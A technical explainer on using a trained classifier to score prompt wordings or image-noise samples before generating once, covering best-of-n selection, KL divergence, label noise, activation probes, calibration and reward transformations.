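# Ranking Candidate Inputs with a Trained Classifier Before Generation

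## The procedure: sample inputs, score them, generate once

A language model generates text from a written prompt, while a text-to-image model takes a prompt and a grid of random numbers, called noise, and refines the noise step by step into a picture. In both cases, the quality of the result depends partly on features of the input that the user does not care about, such as which of several equivalent phrasings the prompt uses or which random numbers the computer drew. Ranking candidate inputs uses this dependence to seek better results without changing the generative model. The user prepares several versions of the input, a trained classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a good result, and the generative model runs only on the version with the highest estimate.

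The dependence can be large. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of standard tests without altering the right answers, for instance by adding typos and stray spaces or by having a language model paraphrase them. On average over six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful word-level change lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning). Paraphrases lowered it less, by 0.4 points for Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5. But the average change can be near zero even when a paraphrase leads the model to answer many more questions correctly and about as many others incorrectly, and a method that chooses a wording for each question separately could take advantage of that.

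### One question, sixteen wordings

Suppose the model is given this maths question. A farm has 14 hens, each hen lays six eggs a week, and the farmer keeps a dozen eggs and sells the rest. How many does she sell in a week? The *item* is the task to be done, in this case the question. The *candidate inputs* are 16 ways of putting it to the model. One lists the facts before asking, another asks first, and another adds a request to work step by step. The *generator* is the language model that will answer, and the *outcome* is whether its answer is 72. For a picture, the item is the image request, the candidate inputs are different draws of noise, and the outcome is usually a grade instead of a yes or no.

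The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Sample 16 candidate inputs. A person may have written them in advance, or a language model may produce them on the spot.
2. Give the item and each candidate to the classifier. For each it returns a number between 0 and 1, the *classifier score*, which is an estimate, made before any answer exists, of the probability that this wording leads to a right answer.
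3. Keep the candidate with the highest score: say 0.78, where the others range from 0.41 to 0.75.
4. Run the generator once, on that candidate, and return whatever comes out.

*Best-of-n* selection draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score; here, n = 16. *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* (Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) describes such a procedure for arithmetic questions, called Prompt-OIRL. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (Kim and Mills, 2026) applies the same approach to image noise, scoring 100 draws and generating one picture.

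The *proxy reward* is the computable score that selection uses in place of what the user wants. In the egg example, it is the classifier score. The *true reward* is what the user wants, which for a choice among wordings is the actual probability that the generator answers correctly when given that wording. It has to be a probability because language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's success rate on a question in this way. It estimates the rate as the share of right answers among repeated runs, with 50 runs per question for the smaller models and five for GPT-OSS-20B, which takes more compute to run.

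Brute force doesn't work for choosing a wording when a new question arrives. At 50 runs per wording, testing 16 wordings takes 800 runs for one question about eggs. Counting right answers also requires an answer key, which a user with a real question does not have. Running each wording once gives 16 answers and no way to tell which to believe. Sun and colleagues give these same two reasons for learning a score. They estimate that testing a single prompt on 10,000 questions costs about one dollar with GPT-3.5-turbo, but learning by trial and error often takes millions of calls. A classifier avoids both problems because it learns beforehand, from questions with known answers, which pairings of question and wording tend to succeed. It can then score wordings for a new question without an answer key or any calls to the generator.

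### Ranking inputs and ranking outputs

Most of the literature uses "best-of-n" for a different procedure. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, describes the usual practice as generate-then-rank. The generator produces n complete outputs, a reward model grades each one given the input, and the output with the highest grade is returned. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) defines this formally as drawing N independent outputs y for one input x and returning the one that maximises a quality function M(y). Ranking inputs instead varies the input and generates only one output.

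*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas by varying the prompt, generating from the variants, and choosing among the finished outputs. On the MBPP programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini solved 82.1% at least once in 100 attempts with an unvaried prompt, and 89.9% when the attempts used different problem-solving instructions. Adding grammatical but irrelevant text to the prompt gave 81.6%, so irrelevant variation did not help. Different wordings evidently lead the model to different solutions. However, the gain took 100 generations per task, and reaching 89.9% in practice would require tests that pick out the working program.

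| Procedure | Scorings | Generations | What the scorer works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank inputs, generate once | n | 1 | The item and the candidate input |
| Generate from one input, rank outputs | n | n | The finished output |
| Vary the input, generate from each, rank outputs | n | n | The finished output |

How much money generating only once saves depends on the cost of scoring each input. Sun and colleagues compared Prompt-OIRL with a method in which the language model answers under every prompt and then judges each of its own answers, which takes two calls per prompt. With six prompts on GPT-3.5-turbo, a question cost $0.00041 under Prompt-OIRL and $0.00558 under self-judgement. With 110 prompts, it cost $0.00062 and $0.10237 respectively, a ratio of about 165. Part of this difference comes from the cost of judging, but even if judging were free, 110 generations at roughly $0.0004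 each would cost about 70 times as much as Prompt-OIRL.

The saving is similar for images if the predictor is small. On an A100 graphics processor, Kim and Mills took 6.4 seconds to generate one picture with SDXL and 0.07 seconds to score 100 noise samples with their fastest predictor. Generating all 100 pictures would have taken more than ten minutes. Another of their predictors, which first runs part of the image model on each noise sample, took 13.9 seconds to score 100 samples. Scoring them and generating one picture therefore took about as long as generating three pictures, so a fair comparison for that predictor is an output ranker that chooses among three pictures.

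The table leaves out the compute needed to produce candidates and to collect training data for the classifier. Drawing noise takes almost no compute, and a fixed list of prompts can be reused for every question, but writing 16 new paraphrases of each question requires extra calls to a language model. To get stable training labels for a prompt evaluator, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing How to Edit*, ran each of 11,530 prompts ten times, for a total of 115,300 generations. Ranking inputs saves 15 generations per question compared with ranking 16 outputs, so it would take about 7,700 questions to offset that many generations, assuming that every generation takes the same compute and scoring takes none. Sun and colleagues avoid most of this work by reusing records from other researchers' benchmarks of existing prompts.

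### What scoring before generation gives up

The classifier scores each candidate before the output is generated, so at best its score equals the candidate's true probability of success. If the top-ranked wording succeeds 80% of the time, the user still gets a wrong answer one time in five, even with a perfect classifier, and no later step catches the error.

Suppose that four of the 16 egg wordings succeed with probability 0.8, eight with 0.6 and four with 0.4. A wording picked at random gives the right answer 60% of the time, and a perfect classifier raises this to 80%. If the model generates once from each wording and the runs are independent, all 16 answers are wrong only about once in seven million tries, so a perfect checker of answers would practically always find a right one. If all 16 wordings had the same success probability of 0.6, ranking the outputs would still help a great deal,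 but ranking the wordings would gain nothing.

Perfect checkers are rare. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that more samples raise the chance that at least one is correct, but accuracy improves only if the selector is reliable enough to find it. A good set of tests for program code comes close to a perfect checker. Open questions usually have no comparable check, so the advantage of ranking outputs is smaller there than my egg arithmetic suggests.

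How much an input ranker can improve outcomes depends on how much of their variation comes from the wording of the prompt and how much from sampling luck. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured both for creative tasks. The prompt accounted for 36.4% of the variance in the originality of the output, and repeated sampling from the same model and prompt accounted for 10.6%. For the quantity of output, the prompt accounted for 4.2% and repeated sampling for 33.7%. Most of the rest came from the choice of model. Ranking prompts could therefore do much to improve originality but very little to increase quantity. The split is less clear for test questions. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's correctness to changes in surface form, but they treat this as an upper bound because they ran each version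 of a question only once, so a lucky run counts as an effect of the wording.

Prediction also seems to get harder the more work the generator does between prompt and answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict success before the first word of the answer. They measured how often a random success scored higher than a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. For GPT-OSS-20B, this fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high one, even as the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the drop was due to the type of probe. The test compared different questions with each other, which is easier than comparing wordings of one question. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found a matching pattern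 within a single run, where probes predicted the correctness of an upcoming answer better the closer they were to it. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) generates all the samples part of the way and chooses among them early, which provides some of this information without generating n full outputs.

Image noise is a special case because the randomness is in the candidate input itself. In DDIM, one of the simplest refinement procedures that Kim and Mills describe, the update formula contains no random draw, so the prompt and starting noise determine the picture. Each noise sample then has a definite grade, and a good enough predictor could score it before generation without losing accuracy. The method is limited by how much a small network can infer from the noise without running the image model.

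### Measuring the strength of selection

Choosing the best of 100 candidates is stronger selection than choosing the best of two. Researchers usually express this strength as the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far selection moves the distribution of candidates from the one sampled. It is zero if selection changes nothing and grows as selection favours originally rare candidates.

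A small case shows the calculation. Suppose half of all the wordings one might sample have a high score and half a low score. Draw two and keep the better. The survivor has a low score only if both did, which happens a quarter of the time, so the probabilities move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25. For each kind of wording, divide the new probability by the old, take the natural logarithm, and weight it by the new probability; then add the results:

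0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131

The divergence, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is 0.46 with four draws and 0.69 with 16, which is almost ln 2. It cannot exceed ln 2, because selection can at most pick a high-scoring wording every time.

When candidates have many different scores, the divergence keeps growing with n, roughly as ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.62 for n = 100. The formula is an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved the bound and used a two-outcome example like the one above to show that the formula is not exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) has the same bound. The formula is close to exact when each possible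 candidate is so rare that the same one hardly ever turns up twice, as with image noise. With a fixed list of six equally likely prompts, it gives too high a value, because the divergence cannot exceed ln 6, or 1.79 nats, for any n.

Both papers are about ranking outputs, but the arithmetic depends only on drawing n samples and keeping the top one, so it also holds for inputs. The divergence then describes the shift in the inputs. The outputs shift by the same amount or less, because selection affects them only through the chosen input.

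KL divergence does not depend on the quality of the scores. With the same n, a scorer that assigned each wording a fixed, arbitrary number would move the distribution as far as an excellent classifier would, without improving the answers. Researchers therefore plot reward against KL divergence. These plots can reveal over-optimisation, where stronger selection raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

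## Training a classifier to predict success from the input

The classifier learns from a record of earlier runs, in which someone gave the generator many inputs and checked the results. Building the record and fitting the classifier takes four steps.

1. Collect items with checkable outcomes, such as maths questions with an answer key or programming tasks with unit tests. For images, a separate grading model can do the checking.
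2. Pair each item with several candidate inputs and run the generator on every pair.
3. Grade each output and store a row with the item, the candidate and the outcome, written as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. Fit a model that takes an item and a candidate and returns a probability, so that rows with a 1 tend to get high probabilities and rows with a 0 low ones.

The rows describe one generator at one setting. If the user changes the randomness of sampling or the amount of reasoning, the success probabilities change and the labels go out of date.

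Success also needs a careful definition. Lugoloobi and colleagues use several, including a correct majority vote over five answers and at least one correct answer out of five. A user who generates only once needs labels from single runs. The at-least-one-of-five rule would label wordings that succeed 40% and 60% of the time as successes in 92% and 99% of cases, which hides most of the difference between them.

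Grading can also introduce errors. A program that extracts the final answer from a response can miss a right answer in an unexpected format. If a wording changed the layout of the answer, more of its right answers would be marked wrong, and the classifier would learn to score that wording low. Misses that were equally common for all wordings would only add noise. Language models also make mistakes as graders. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, had the small model Qwen3-1.7B sort its own 784 answers into correct, wrong and refusal, then compared its grades with those of a larger model that could search the web. The agreement between the two sets of grades was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

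### The cross-entropy loss

The usual training objective is the *cross-entropy loss*. For a row with outcome y and predicted probability p, it is

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

For each row, only the first term applies if the output succeeded, and only the second if it failed. The model computes an unbounded number z and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so z = 0 gives 0.5 and z = 1.27 gives 0.78. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all rows.

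Here are three wordings of the egg question, with one run each.

| Wording | Predicted p | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts first | 0.78 | 1 | −ln(0.78) = 0.248 |
| Question first | 0.41 | 0 | −ln(0.59) = 0.528 |
| Step by step | 0.75 | 0 | −ln(0.25) = 1.386 |

The average loss is 0.721. A model that predicted 0.5 every time would get 0.693, so the classifier does slightly worse than that on these rows. Most of its loss comes from the last row, which could be chance, since a wording with a true success rate of 75% still fails on one run in four.

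Over many rows the luck averages out. If a wording succeeds with probability 0.6, the expected loss from predicting p is −0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p). This is 0.984 at p = 0.9, 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.673 at p = 0.6, which is the minimum. For any success probability, the expected loss is lowest when p equals that probability. A flexible enough model with enough data therefore learns to predict the probability, even though the labels are all zeros and ones. Squared error has the same property, and Lugoloobi and colleagues use it when the label is a measured success rate instead of a single pass or fail.

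### Why one output is a noisy label

If an input has a 0.6 probability of success, a single run still labels it 0 or 1. Such labels average out to the true probability over many runs, but each one is off by at least 0.4. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) uses labels of this kind for a related task, estimating partway through a model's reasoning how likely the final answer is to be correct. It labels several successive states of the same run with that run's one binary outcome.

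Repeated runs reduce the noise. If the true success probability is q, the typical error of an average over K runs is √(q(1 − q)/K). For q = 0.6, that is 0.49 with one run, 0.22 with five and 0.07 with 50. Less noise also makes the ranking more reliable. If two egg wordings succeed 80% and 60% of the time, the better one scores higher only 32% of the time with one run each, because the two usually tie. With five runs each, this rises to 64%, and with 50 to about 98%.

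Small samples can also make a mediocre input look reliable. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) notes that a model with a true success rate of 0.5 has a 0.31 probability of succeeding on at least three of four attempts. Bulut took 148 cases in which a small model had solved a maths problem on one, two or three of four attempts, and doubled the number of attempts to eight. The model succeeded at most twice in 55 cases, three to five times in another 55, and at least six times in 38. The extra attempts therefore removed some of the noise, but many success probabilities do lie in the middle.

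This makes any estimate near one half ambiguous. The generator may be known to give mixed results on that input, or there may be too few runs to tell whether it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. *ThinkPrior* (2026), a method for choosing training questions, has to deal with this ambiguity.

With 50,000 generations, one could label 50,000 pairs once each or 1,000 pairs 50 times each. The first option is usually better for training, because the classifier can average over similar pairs and each new pair adds new information. Testing requires repeated runs, because checking whether the classifier ranked the wordings of one question correctly requires a good estimate of each wording's success rate.

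### What the classifier works from

One way to turn the input into numbers is with a *text embedding*, a fixed-length list that a language model produces to represent a piece of text. Sun and colleagues use one embedding of 1,536 numbers for the question and another for the prompt. They feed both to gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They also tried neural networks, but these kept ending up with the same prediction for every question-prompt pair.

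They also tried training on pairs of prompts for the same question, one that had worked and one that hadn't. This should suit ranking well, because the difficulty of the question cancels out, but it did worse than the ordinary classifier in the one setting where they compared the two.

Embeddings are cheap, at about $0.0002 per 100 prompts by Sun and colleagues' estimate, and they work even when the generator is available only through a paid interface. Their weakness is that they come from a different model than the generator. Embedding models tend to place texts with the same meaning close together, so the classifier may receive nearly identical inputs for two paraphrases that the generator handles very differently.

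A linear probe uses the generator's own activations instead. A language model passes the prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe takes the list for a token at or near the end of the prompt, where the model has already processed both the item and the wording. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results to get z, and applies the sigmoid. This requires access to the model's internals and a new probe for each generator.

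A probe also requires the generator to read every candidate, though not to answer it. Suppose each egg wording is 100 tokens long. At the prices Lugoloobi and colleagues use for GPT-OSS-20B, $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written, reading 16 wordings costs $0.000112. Writing a 300-token answer costs $0.00009, so scoring the wordings costs slightly more than answering once. But if the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer costs $0.0015 and scoring adds about 7%.

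The model can stop computing at the layer the probe reads. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which probes models on physics questions, the best layer was 64% of the way through a Qwen model and 69% through a DeepSeek model. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) most often selected layer 30 of 36. Stopping there or at the earlier layers saves between a sixth and a little over a third of the computation for each rejected wording.

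### Two studies of prediction before generation

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested probes on models from 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, mostly on maths. Their largest dataset, MATH, had 6,000 questions for training, 1,500 for choosing the layer and other settings, and 5,000 for testing. They compared the linear probe with a small neural network on the same activations and with two baselines that use only the text. One baseline counts the words in the question, and the other, TF-IDF, records which words occur and gives more weight to rare ones.

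Di Cicco studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The model wrote one program per task, of at most 1,024 tokens, and 40.1% of the programs passed the unit tests. For each task, Di Cicco recorded the 2,560 activations at the last prompt token in each of layers 29 to 36. Di Cicco then compressed the activations to a smaller set of numbers that kept 95% of their variance and fitted a logistic regression, a linear model trained with the cross-entropy loss.

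Both studies again use the *AUROC*, which is how often a random success outscores a random failure. The maths rows below use the majority vote over five answers as the outcome, and the code row uses a single attempt.

| Generator | Test set | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 0.838 | 0.771 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.717 | 0.582 | 0.62 |
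| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 0.845 | 0.761 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | 0.784 | 0.568 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench | 0.881 | not tested | 0.657 |

The activations contain information about success that simple text features miss. On MATH, though, the words of the question alone give 0.76 to 0.77, which means much of what the probe predicts there can also be predicted from the text. The neural network did no better than the linear probe in these maths settings.

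Some of Lugoloobi and colleagues' averages are less reliable than the MATH results. The probe's average score fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned longer, but that average covers three test sets, and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 questions. At the high reasoning setting the model got 28 of them right, so the probe's score of 0.375 there depends on two failures. On MATH the probe did about as well at the high setting (0.855) as at the low one (0.848). Its score did fall on two other sets of reasonable size, from 0.767 to 0.680 on GSM8K and from 0.793 to 0.691 on questions from the AMC school competitions. The non-linear probe's better average at the high setting is unreliable for the same reason, because that probe beat the linear one only on AIME.

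Probes also transfer poorly between types of questions in some models. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.850 on MATH, while one trained on the easier GSM8K questions scored 0.540 on MATH, close to guessing. The training questions therefore need to resemble the ones users will ask.

### Prompt length and other shortcuts

Longer programming tasks tend to be harder, so a probe could do well just by detecting how long the prompt is. Di Cicco tested for this by removing the linear effect of length from the activations. Using only the training tasks, the procedure fits a line that predicts each of the 2,560 activation values from the number of prompt tokens, then subtracts the prediction. A probe on the remainders still reached 0.842, compared with 0.881 before the subtraction and 0.657 for a classifier that used length alone.

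A linear classifier could miss a curved relationship between length and success, so Di Cicco also trained three non-linear models on prompt length: a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network. They scored between 0.642 and 0.657, no better than the linear classifier. Length therefore does not account for most of the probe's performance.

Other properties of the text might have helped the probe. The tasks range from easy to hard, and the study has no baseline that uses the difficulty label or the words of the task. The words alone can predict success well on this benchmark. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' LiveCodeBench results, TF-IDF reached between 0.83 and 0.86 for the three smaller models, although it was predicting whether at least one of five attempts would produce a working program. The limit of 1,024 tokens may also have helped, if the probe could detect tasks whose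 solutions were too long to fit.

Kazei makes a stricter comparison, between each probe and the best of four text-based baselines, one of which includes the question's expected difficulty. On 784 factual questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline, which is within the variation between test folds. On two other sets of factual questions, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points. Whether activations are worth the extra effort over text features seems to depend on the generator, so it makes sense to run the text-only baseline first when building a ranker.

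### Telling items apart is not ordering variants

Neither of the two probe studies tested ranking candidate inputs. Both used a single prompt per question or task, so a high score shows that the probe can predict which items the generator will get right, but not that it can predict which of 16 wordings of one item will work best. A probe that measured only the difficulty of the egg question would give all 16 wordings the same score, so it couldn't help choose among them.

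Bulut states the problem as a formula for repeated attempts at the same problems:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. With one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC doesn't measure differences between attempts at the same problem. Bulut also reconstructed an earlier result in which a probe predicted success from the first few tokens of an answer. At the fourth token, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, which is no better than guessing.

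*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the same gap. It tested four measures of how certain a model was about each token it wrote. For all five models and every measure, certainty separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Its probe could still distinguish between two answers to the same question, but it used activations from the first 48 tokens of the reasoning.

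These three works compare different outputs from the same input. Those runs are identical before generation, so no input classifier could tell them apart. Different wordings produce different activations at the end of the prompt, so a probe could rank them if those differences predict success. *Confidence Without Cause* comes closer to testing this, with families of four renderings of each physics question. Its probe predicted which families the model was sensitive to with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for TF-IDF. That could help a user decide which questions to rework, but it does not pick the best rendering.

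### Which data to hold out

A random split of the rows can make a classifier look far better than it is. It would put some wordings of the egg question in the training data and others in the test data. The classifier could then predict the test rows well just by learning that the egg question is easy, which would not help it with a new question. All rows for an item must therefore go on the same side of the split. *Confidence Without Cause* holds out whole families for this reason, and Bulut groups attempts by problem. Di Cicco has only one row per task, so this leak cannot occur.

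Whether to hold out candidates as well depends on how people will use the classifier.

| Held out | Use that it imitates |
|---|---|
| Items | New questions with a fixed list of prompts |
| Candidates | Recurring tasks with newly written prompts |
| Items and candidates | New questions with newly written prompts, or new image requests with fresh noise |

Sun and colleagues test their classifier on new questions, paired with either the training prompts or new prompts. Predicting success is harder with new prompts. After training on five prompts, the classifier predicted whether LLaMA-2-7B would succeed on one set of arithmetic questions with 79.5% accuracy for the training prompts and 65.8% for new ones. Some of the gap may come from different success rates under the new prompts. But a classifier trained on thousands of questions and only five prompts has very little evidence about what makes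 a prompt work, and more questions would not fix that.

Choosing the layer or other settings also requires data that are not used in the final test. Di Cicco repeats the whole procedure on 50 random splits and each time chooses the layer using only the training tasks. Picking the layer with the best test score would have inflated the result. The choice needs plenty of data, too. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning, the layer that Lugoloobi and colleagues chose scored 0.761 on the AIME validation questions but 0.286 on the 30 test questions.

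Programming tasks are also split by each model's release date, because the generator's training data may include older tasks and their solutions. A classifier trained on those tasks would learn to predict what the generator has memorized, and its scores would be too high for new tasks.

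## When a probability can serve as a reward

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If a wording leads to a right answer with probability q, its expected reward is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the expected reward is the true success probability, q. This is why Sun and colleagues can use their classifier's score as a proxy reward in Prompt-OIRL. If a success earns a and a failure earns b instead, the expected reward is b + (a − b)q, which ranks inputs in the same order as q as long as a is greater than b.

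The probability of success can serve as a reward only if every success is equally good and every failure equally bad. Suppose a user grades essays from 0 to 10 and counts 8 or more as a success. One prompt wording always produces a 7. Another produces a 10 in 60% of runs and a 2 in the rest, for an average of 6.8. A classifier trained to predict success would score the second wording higher, by 0.6 to 0, although its average grade is lower. A user who cares about the average should train a model to predict the grade instead. Similarly, a confident wrong answer may do more harm than a refusal, but both get the label 0.

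### Best-of-n uses only the order

A classifier's output can be written as a probability p, as its logarithm ln(p), or as the *log-odds* ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the number z the classifier computes before applying the sigmoid. Here are all three for the egg question.

| Wording | p | ln(p) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts first | 0.78 | −0.248 | 1.266 |
| Step by step | 0.75 | −0.288 | 1.099 |
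| Question first | 0.41 | −0.892 | −0.364 |

The order is the same in every column, so best-of-n picks the same wording. This holds for any strictly increasing function of the scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the average true reward after best-of-n selection as

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

Here u is a candidate's rank, the share of candidates with lower scores, and Q(u) is the average true reward at that rank. The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ gives how often the winner of n draws comes from each rank. The scores themselves do not appear in the formula.

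Rounding can make ranking by probability differ from ranking by log-odds, z. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so candidates with z = 7 and z = 10 tie when ranked by probability. Ties are common even among unbounded rewards. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), which ranks outputs, stored its rewards in bfloat16 and found that only 6% to 40% of the values for a prompt were distinct, depending on the setup. Ranking by z in higher precision avoids most of these ties.

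Ranking depends only on the order of the scores within an item. If a classifier scored every wording of the egg question 0.2 too low, the same wording would still rank first. A classifier can therefore rank wordings perfectly even if its estimates of each question's difficulty are far off.

### Where the scale matters

The size of the scores matters when a system does more than take the highest one. For example, randomised selection methods such as soft best-of-n draw a candidate at random but favour those with higher scores. How strongly they favour them depends on the scale of the scores.

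The ranking from averaging several classifiers can also depend on whether you average probabilities or log-odds. Suppose two classifiers give wording A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, and both give wording B 0.80. B has the higher average probability, 0.80 against 0.745. But A has the higher average log-odds, 2.30 against 1.39, because log-odds grow quickly as the probability approaches 1.

The same problem comes up when a result must meet several requirements, such as an image that must match the request and have no visible defects. If the two requirements are independent for a given candidate, the probability of meeting both is the product of the two probabilities, so the score should be the sum of their logarithms. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compare a candidate that scores 0.9 on both requirements with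 one that scores 0.45 and 0.99. Adding log-odds gives the two candidates equal scores, although the first is about 1.8 times as likely to meet both requirements.

Weighing success against cost requires accurate probabilities. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents. The step-by-step wording has a score of 0.78 and costs 1 cent to run, while a short wording has a score of 0.75 and costs 0.2 cents. By these scores, the short wording is better, with an expected net value of 7.3 cents against 6.8. But if the step-by-step wording really succeeds 90% of the time, its expected net value is 8 cents, so the scores lead to the wrong choice even though they rank the two wordings' chances of success correctly. Acceptance thresholds, which reject a candidate whose score is too low, also require accurate probabilities.

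These uses need *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the item–candidate pairs that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.7, 70% succeed. Calibration doesn't guarantee correct ranking, since a classifier that gives every pair the overall success rate is calibrated but can't rank anything. A classifier can also rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it halves every true probability.

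Duplicating successes to balance the training data is common, and it can destroy a classifier's calibration without changing the order of the candidates. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting error in a related type of reward model. If only 10% of runs succeed and a developer duplicates successes until they make up half of the training rows, the error adds ln(0.5/0.1) − ln(0.5/0.9) = 2.20 to every log-odds. A wording that succeeds 10% of the time would then get a score of 0.5. Subtracting 2.20 from every log-odds would restore the probabilities.

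Good calibration on average can also hide errors that cancel out. If a classifier gives every wording 0.6, but half of them succeed 80% of the time and half 40%, it is calibrated overall but wrong about every wording. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that calibration error measured over several pooled datasets mixes the errors of the individual datasets. The top-ranked candidates may also be less well calibrated than the rest, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high (the winner's curse).

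### Weighting candidates by their chance of success

There is a natural way to use success probabilities in randomised selection. Let π₀(c) be the probability of sampling candidate c, and q(c) its success probability. If one runs many sampled candidates and keeps only those that led to a success, Bayes' rule gives the share of each candidate among them:

P(c | success) = π₀(c) q(c) / q̄

where q̄ is the average success probability. Weighting candidates by q thus gives the distribution of candidates given success.

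In the earlier example, a quarter of the egg wordings succeed with probability 0.8, half with 0.6 and a quarter with 0.4, for an average of 0.6. These groups make up 33% (0.25 × 0.8/0.6), 50% and 17% of successful runs, respectively. Drawing a wording from this distribution raises the success rate to 63.3%. This is a small gain compared with best-of-n, which reaches 80% if the scores are perfect and the sample contains one of the best wordings.

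The same distribution solves an optimisation problem that is common in training language models. The problem is to find the distribution π that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from π₀:

average of r(c) under π − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

π\*(c) = π₀(c) e^(r(c)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(c) = β ln(π\*(c)/π₀(c)) + β ln(Z). Substituting this into the objective turns it into

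β ln(Z) − β × KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best choice. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π₀ as a prior belief and e^(r/β) as evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof.

With r = ln(q) and β = 1, the factor e^(r/β) equals q. The best distribution is then the distribution of candidates given success, which is why Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use the log-probability of a good result as the reward. A smaller β selects more strongly. With β = 1/10, the weight is q¹⁰, the probability that ten independent runs all succeed. For the egg wordings, this raises the success rate to 78%. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the best candidates, as in best-of-n with a very large n.

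Other rewards give different weights, even with the same β.

| Reward, with β = 1 | Weight | Share of 0.8 wordings | Share of 0.6 wordings | Share of 0.4 wordings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | e^q | 30% | 50% | 20% | 62.0% |
| ln(q) | q | 33% | 50% | 17% | 63.3% |
| Log-odds | q/(1 − q) | 52% | 39% | 9% | 68.7% |

The log-odds reward does best in this table only because it selects more strongly at β = 1. Its disadvantage is that it can strongly favor one response over another when both are almost certainly good. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare two responses with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 of being good. If they start out equally likely, the log-odds reward makes the second about ten times as likely as the first, while the log-probability reward makes it only 1.01 times as likely. A user would hardly notice the difference, and a learned model probably can't measure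 it reliably. At low probabilities the two rewards nearly agree, since going from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the weight about tenfold under both.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also tested this choice by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful or harmless. The log-probability reward, measured relative to a reference response, gave more improvement than the raw log-odds for the same KL divergence. They trained the generator instead of selecting inputs, but a randomised input selector would have the same problem with overconfident scores.

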